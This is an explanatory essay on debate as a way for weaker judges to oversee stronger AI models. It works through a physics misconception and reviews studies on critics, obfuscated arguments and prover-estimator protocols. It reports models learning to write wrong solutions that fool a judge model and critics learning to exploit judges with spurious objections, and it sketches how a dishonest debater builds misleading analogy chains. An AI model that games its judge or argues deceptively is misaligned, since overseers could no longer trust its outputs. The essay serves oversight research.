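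Getting a model to extend a correct answer may be harder. Carro and colleagues assigned model judges true or false general beliefs in their instructions. With false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 judged correctly 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, which still left four in five judgments wrong. These figures are weak evidence about real misconceptions because the instructions told the models to answer from the assigned point of view unless the debate gave strong enough reasons to change their judgment. A model that kept its answer may have been following the instruction to maintain that point of view.

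Without assigned beliefs, the same models were mostly right before the debate, and debating sometimes made them less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, while GPT-5.2's rose from 84.8% to 90.4%.

More debate seems to help a judge that can't solve the problem alone. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where a model's verdicts serve as the training signal, an extra rebuttal made a deliberately weakened judge almost as accurate as the normal judge was without it. However, the weakened judge lacked ability and wasn't defending a false belief.

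A model trained on physics textbooks will probably answer that the table pushes up on the book, so the standard chain of analogies would teach it nothing. Its misconceptions will be about other things, and the cases that students find obvious may not help correct them. Someone would have to run the diagnostic test again for each new model.

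## Whether an opponent can expose a faulty chain

A dishonest debater can also build a chain of comparisons, but an opponent can attack it. This protects the judge only if the opponent can find the fault and the judge can recognise it.

### A spring and a shut door

Suppose again that the judge in the debate about the book on the table thinks tables only block things. The honest debater uses the cases from the classroom lesson: a hand on a spring, then a book on foam, on a flexible board and on the table.

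The dishonest debater starts with a shut door, which keeps people out of a room without pushing anyone. The debater then says that a trapdoor, which is a door in a floor, keeps people out of a cellar in the same way. Finally, the debater argues that a table with a book on it is like a shut trapdoor, so the table keeps the book off the floor without pushing it.

This chain also starts from a correct intuition, because a door doesn't push anyone when nobody leans on it. It is shorter than the honest chain and ends with what the judge already believed, so the judge has little reason to look for a mistake.

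The honest debater can ask which feature the door and the trapdoor share. Both are in the way, but only the trapdoor has someone's weight on it, so when they open, the person on the trapdoor falls and the person outside the door stays put. A fair comparison would use a door that someone is leaning on.

Adding that a door pushes back on anyone who leans on it is risky, because this is close to the case of the fist and the brick wall, which failed as an anchor. A swing door with a spring in its hinge is probably safer, since the judge can imagine it pushing back.

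The honest debater can also ask what stays constant along each chain. In the dishonest chain, every object stops things from getting through. But the spring does this too, and the judge already accepts that the spring pushes. An object can therefore block and push at once, so it doesn't follow that the table doesn't push. This may be the honest debater's best argument, because it uses only what the judge already believes.

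The dishonest debater can ask the same question about the spring chain. The spring sinks by centimetres, the board by millimetres and the table by no visible amount, so perhaps the push is shrinking to nothing too. A physicist would answer that the book isn't falling in any of these cases, so the push must equal its weight. But this judge thinks an object can stop a fall by blocking it, without pushing, so the answer assumes what is in dispute.

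Evidence about bending could help here. A table that works like a spring should sink a little under a load and rise again afterwards, while there is no reason to expect a table that only blocks to move. In the demonstration with the mirror, the spot of light moves when someone stands on the desk.

The dishonest debater might reply that the desk gives way without pushing, like wet clay. Clay pushes too, but many judges wouldn't think so. The honest debater can then ask what happens when the person steps off. Clay keeps its dent, but the desk rises and the spot goes back, as it would if the mirror were on a spring. The dishonest debater then has to deny the observation or explain why a spring pushes but a springy desk doesn't.

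### Why one broken link may be enough

A chain fails if any of its links fails, so an opponent needs to refute only one. In the exchange above, the honest debater could accept that a table is like a trapdoor and attack only the comparison with the door.

Some results from 2026 suggest that this advantage is real. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one language model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another agent, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right ones it rejected hardly changed. The critic's opening statement produced nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable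 difference.

A critic can also help a judge stay reliable during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained a model to solve maths problems, using a weaker judge model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model increasingly learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the share of correct solutions peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%.

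These experiments used problems where an objection can be decisive. If a critic names an input that makes a program fail, anyone can run the program on that input and confirm the failure. A break in an analogy is harder to demonstrate, because the judge has to agree that the difference between the two cases matters.

### Real breaks and invented ones

Even on coding problems, a good objection helps only if the judge examines it. In the two combinations of models where debate didn't help, the judge checked the solution much less often when there was a critic. It summarised the critic's disagreement instead of testing it. These critics were also no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it isn't clear which problem mattered more. A person who is sure that tables only block things might likewise hear the argument about the trapdoor, note that the debaters disagree,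 and keep their original opinion.

A dishonest opponent can also make a sound chain look broken. Any two cases differ in many ways, and the opponent needs only one difference that seems important. It could say that springs are made to push and tables aren't, which is true but doesn't affect the force.

In preliminary runs of the maths experiment without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, although many of the solutions were presumably right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

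Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped the critic from taking over but left less room for careful explanation. The limit didn't apply to the original solution. The same arrangement might suit bridging, since 150 words is plenty for attacking one link but very little for taking a sceptical judge through four cases.

### Errors that nobody can locate

An honest opponent may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They encountered it in debates between people about physics questions. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every question they had been studying.

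Their simplest illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and both debaters may be unable to find them. The smaller factor must lie below the number's square root. Suppose the dishonest debater divides that range into a thousand intervals and claims that each one contains no factor. One of the thousand claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which, and a random check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it.

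Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain why factors are hard to find. They worry more about a general recipe for defending a false answer F. The debater picks a related statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of these claims is false: the second if A is true, and the first if it isn't. The debater then splits both claims the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one of them is false.

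Honest arguments can be long, so a judge can't simply distrust long ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics. Each already had twenty or thirty claims, though much of it was still unwritten, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check, or robust enough that a few mistakes wouldn't overturn it.

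A bridging chain usually has only a few cases, so the judge can examine every link, which is an advantage over an argument with a thousand steps. But a debater can divide an error among the links so that each contains too little of it to look wrong.

For example, the dishonest debater could fill the gap between the door and the trapdoor by tilting the door backwards one degree at a time. If a one-kilogram book rests against the door, with a small ledge to stop it sliding off, the door pushes on the book at right angles to the door's surface with a force of 9.8 × sin θ newtons, where θ is the door's tilt from upright. This force rises from zero when the door is upright to 9.8 newtons when it is flat. None of the 90 steps adds more than 0.17 newtons, about the weight of three or four sheets of paper.

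A judge or opponent who only compares each position with the next will find nothing wrong. But the honest debater can skip the intermediate steps, compare the upright door with the flat one, and ask what changed. This leaves the debater better off than with the thousand intervals, where the one false claim is hidden from everybody.

### Protocols that don't require finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which the honest opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, answers the question. The other, the estimator, says how likely it thinks the possible answers are. The debate then goes through these steps:

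1. The prover breaks the answer into smaller claims.
2. The estimator says how likely each claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks a claim whose estimate it thinks is wrong, and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim, until they reach one small enough for a person to judge.

The prover's initial reward depends on how far the estimator agrees with the prover's answer. After that, the prover gains only by predicting which way an estimate is off, and it gains more the further off the estimate is.

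With the thousand intervals, the estimator can give each claim a 99.9% chance of being true, which fits its belief that one of them is false. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so whichever interval it picks, the estimate will almost certainly be off by only a tenth of a percentage point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw.

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it can answer all the smaller claims correctly and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. In a stable argument, if each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small. If the only available arguments are unstable, the prover loses even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the rules can't distinguish true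 unstable arguments from false ones.

Another limit is that the guarantee against a dishonest prover holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The bound on the estimator's work also grows about eightfold with each extra claim in a round, so a round can't have many claims. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol with a guarantee for each question. The prover says which of its smaller claims are true. Its opponent can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes. Otherwise, the opponent picks one of the claims at random, with odds that depend on how the claims support the conclusion, and the debate continues with that claim.

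Suppose a prover argues that most papers on a topic support some conclusion, claiming that two thirds do. If most papers don't support it, the prover must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. A paper picked at random from the two thirds then has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3), or one in four, chance of being misdescribed, so the argument has a sensitivity of 4. An argument that needs all of its n claims has a sensitivity of n, because a single false claim is enough to make it fail.

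If a debate has d rounds, each with sensitivity ρ, it catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, that minimum is 1 in 64, so the opponent needs many repetitions to be confident of catching a lie. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only access human judgment by asking people questions.

Short bridging chains do quite well by this measure. The lesson about the book has three links between its four cases, plus the claim that the spring pushes. It depends on all four claims, so its sensitivity is 4, the same as for the papers. The 90 steps of the tilting door would give a sensitivity of at least 90.

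A debater could also make an argument easier to check by offering three separate chains of four claims each, instead of one long chain, and saying that any one of them proves the conclusion. If the conclusion is false, every chain must contain a false claim, so an opponent who checks one random claim from any chain has at least a one in four chance of finding a false one. With a single chain of twelve claims, the minimum would be one in twelve.

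### Whether a comparison can be a claim

All of this assumes that each link is either true or false, but "A flexible board is like a table" is neither until someone says how the two are alike. The prover-estimator rules also require a probability for each claim. A probability of 70% for this one could mean a 70% chance that the board and the table work the same way, or it could mean that they are alike in most respects but not all.

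A debater could restate the link as "if the board pushes up on the book, so does the table". This claim is either true or false, but a judge who thinks that boards push and tables don't may reject it, which returns the debate to the original misconception. The theorems don't help, because they assume that human judgment of the smallest claims is correct.

The older rules that Barnes and Christiano describe suit analogies better in some ways. Under these rules, the judge decides which of two answers is better, not whether a claim is true. A judge could therefore decide a question of degree, such as whether a book on a table is more like a book on a board or more like a person outside a shut door. If a debater's statements are each true but misleading together, the opponent can make this the subject of the next round.

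Cross-examination would help with ambiguous words. The dishonest debater relies on the phrase "keeps people out", which for the door means being in the way and for the trapdoor also means holding someone up. The opponent could ask a copy of the debater, saved before it mentioned the trapdoor, whether the phrase covers holding someone up. If the copy says no, the comparison with the trapdoor fails. If it says yes, the claim that keeping people out takes no push is no longer obvious. However, Barnes and Christiano say these rules don't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

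### An experiment that could settle it

The following experiment is a new suggestion. It would measure what judges believe, then let honest and dishonest debaters try to change those beliefs. Its four conditions would vary whether the debaters may use bridging and whether they face an opponent.

The judges would be adults who haven't studied much physics. They would first answer questions and rate their confidence, so that the researchers know who holds which misconception. Barnes and Christiano found that many online judges were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so they screened them with five reasoning questions and an easy physics quiz. They kept people who got all the reasoning questions right and at least one physics question wrong. The same screening would be useful here.

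Half of the debates should concern questions the judge got wrong, and half should concern questions the judge got right, such as whether water presses harder at the bottom of a deep pool than near the top. Otherwise a judge could do well by always choosing the more surprising answer, and the experiment couldn't show whether people give up true beliefs because of false chains.

A debater forbidden to use bridging could still compare the disputed case with one other case, such as the table with a spring, but couldn't add any cases in between. The classroom trials had no such condition. A debater with no opponent should argue for the wrong answer half the time. Both sides should have the same number of words and the same chance to try out their cases on other people beforehand.

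Each judge would give a verdict and the probability that it is right. The researchers could then measure accuracy and calibration, which is how well judges' confidence matches how often they are right. One useful score that reflects both is the squared difference between the judge's probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A judge who is 90% confident in a wrong verdict scores 0.81, and one who is 60% confident in it scores 0.36.

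An experiment would need about 370 judges per condition, each seeing one debate, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 55% to 65%. The total would be about 1,500 judges, roughly three times as many as Carro and colleagues used in 2026. Testing whether bridging raises accuracy ten percentage points more with an opponent than without one would take about twice as many judges.

The result would favour bridging if, with an opponent present, bridging made judges more accurate on the questions they had got wrong and no less accurate on the others. Their calibration should also improve, or at least not get worse.

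If bridging helped honest and dishonest debaters equally, that would count against it. Suppose that, without an opponent, bridging raises the share of judges an honest debater persuades from 60% to 75%, and the share a dishonest one persuades from 50% to 65%. Both debaters become more convincing, but overall accuracy stays at 55%. If adding an opponent then raised accuracy more with bridging than without it, that would be good evidence that opponents can expose faulty chains.

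If honest chains worked well alone but lost their advantage against an opponent, it would probably be because dishonest debaters can make sound chains look broken. Bridging would then be useful to teachers but not to debaters. The worst result would be judges becoming more confident but no more accurate, which Carro and colleagues found when an AI system argued alone to human judges. Anyone using the verdicts would then have less reason to trust the confident ones.
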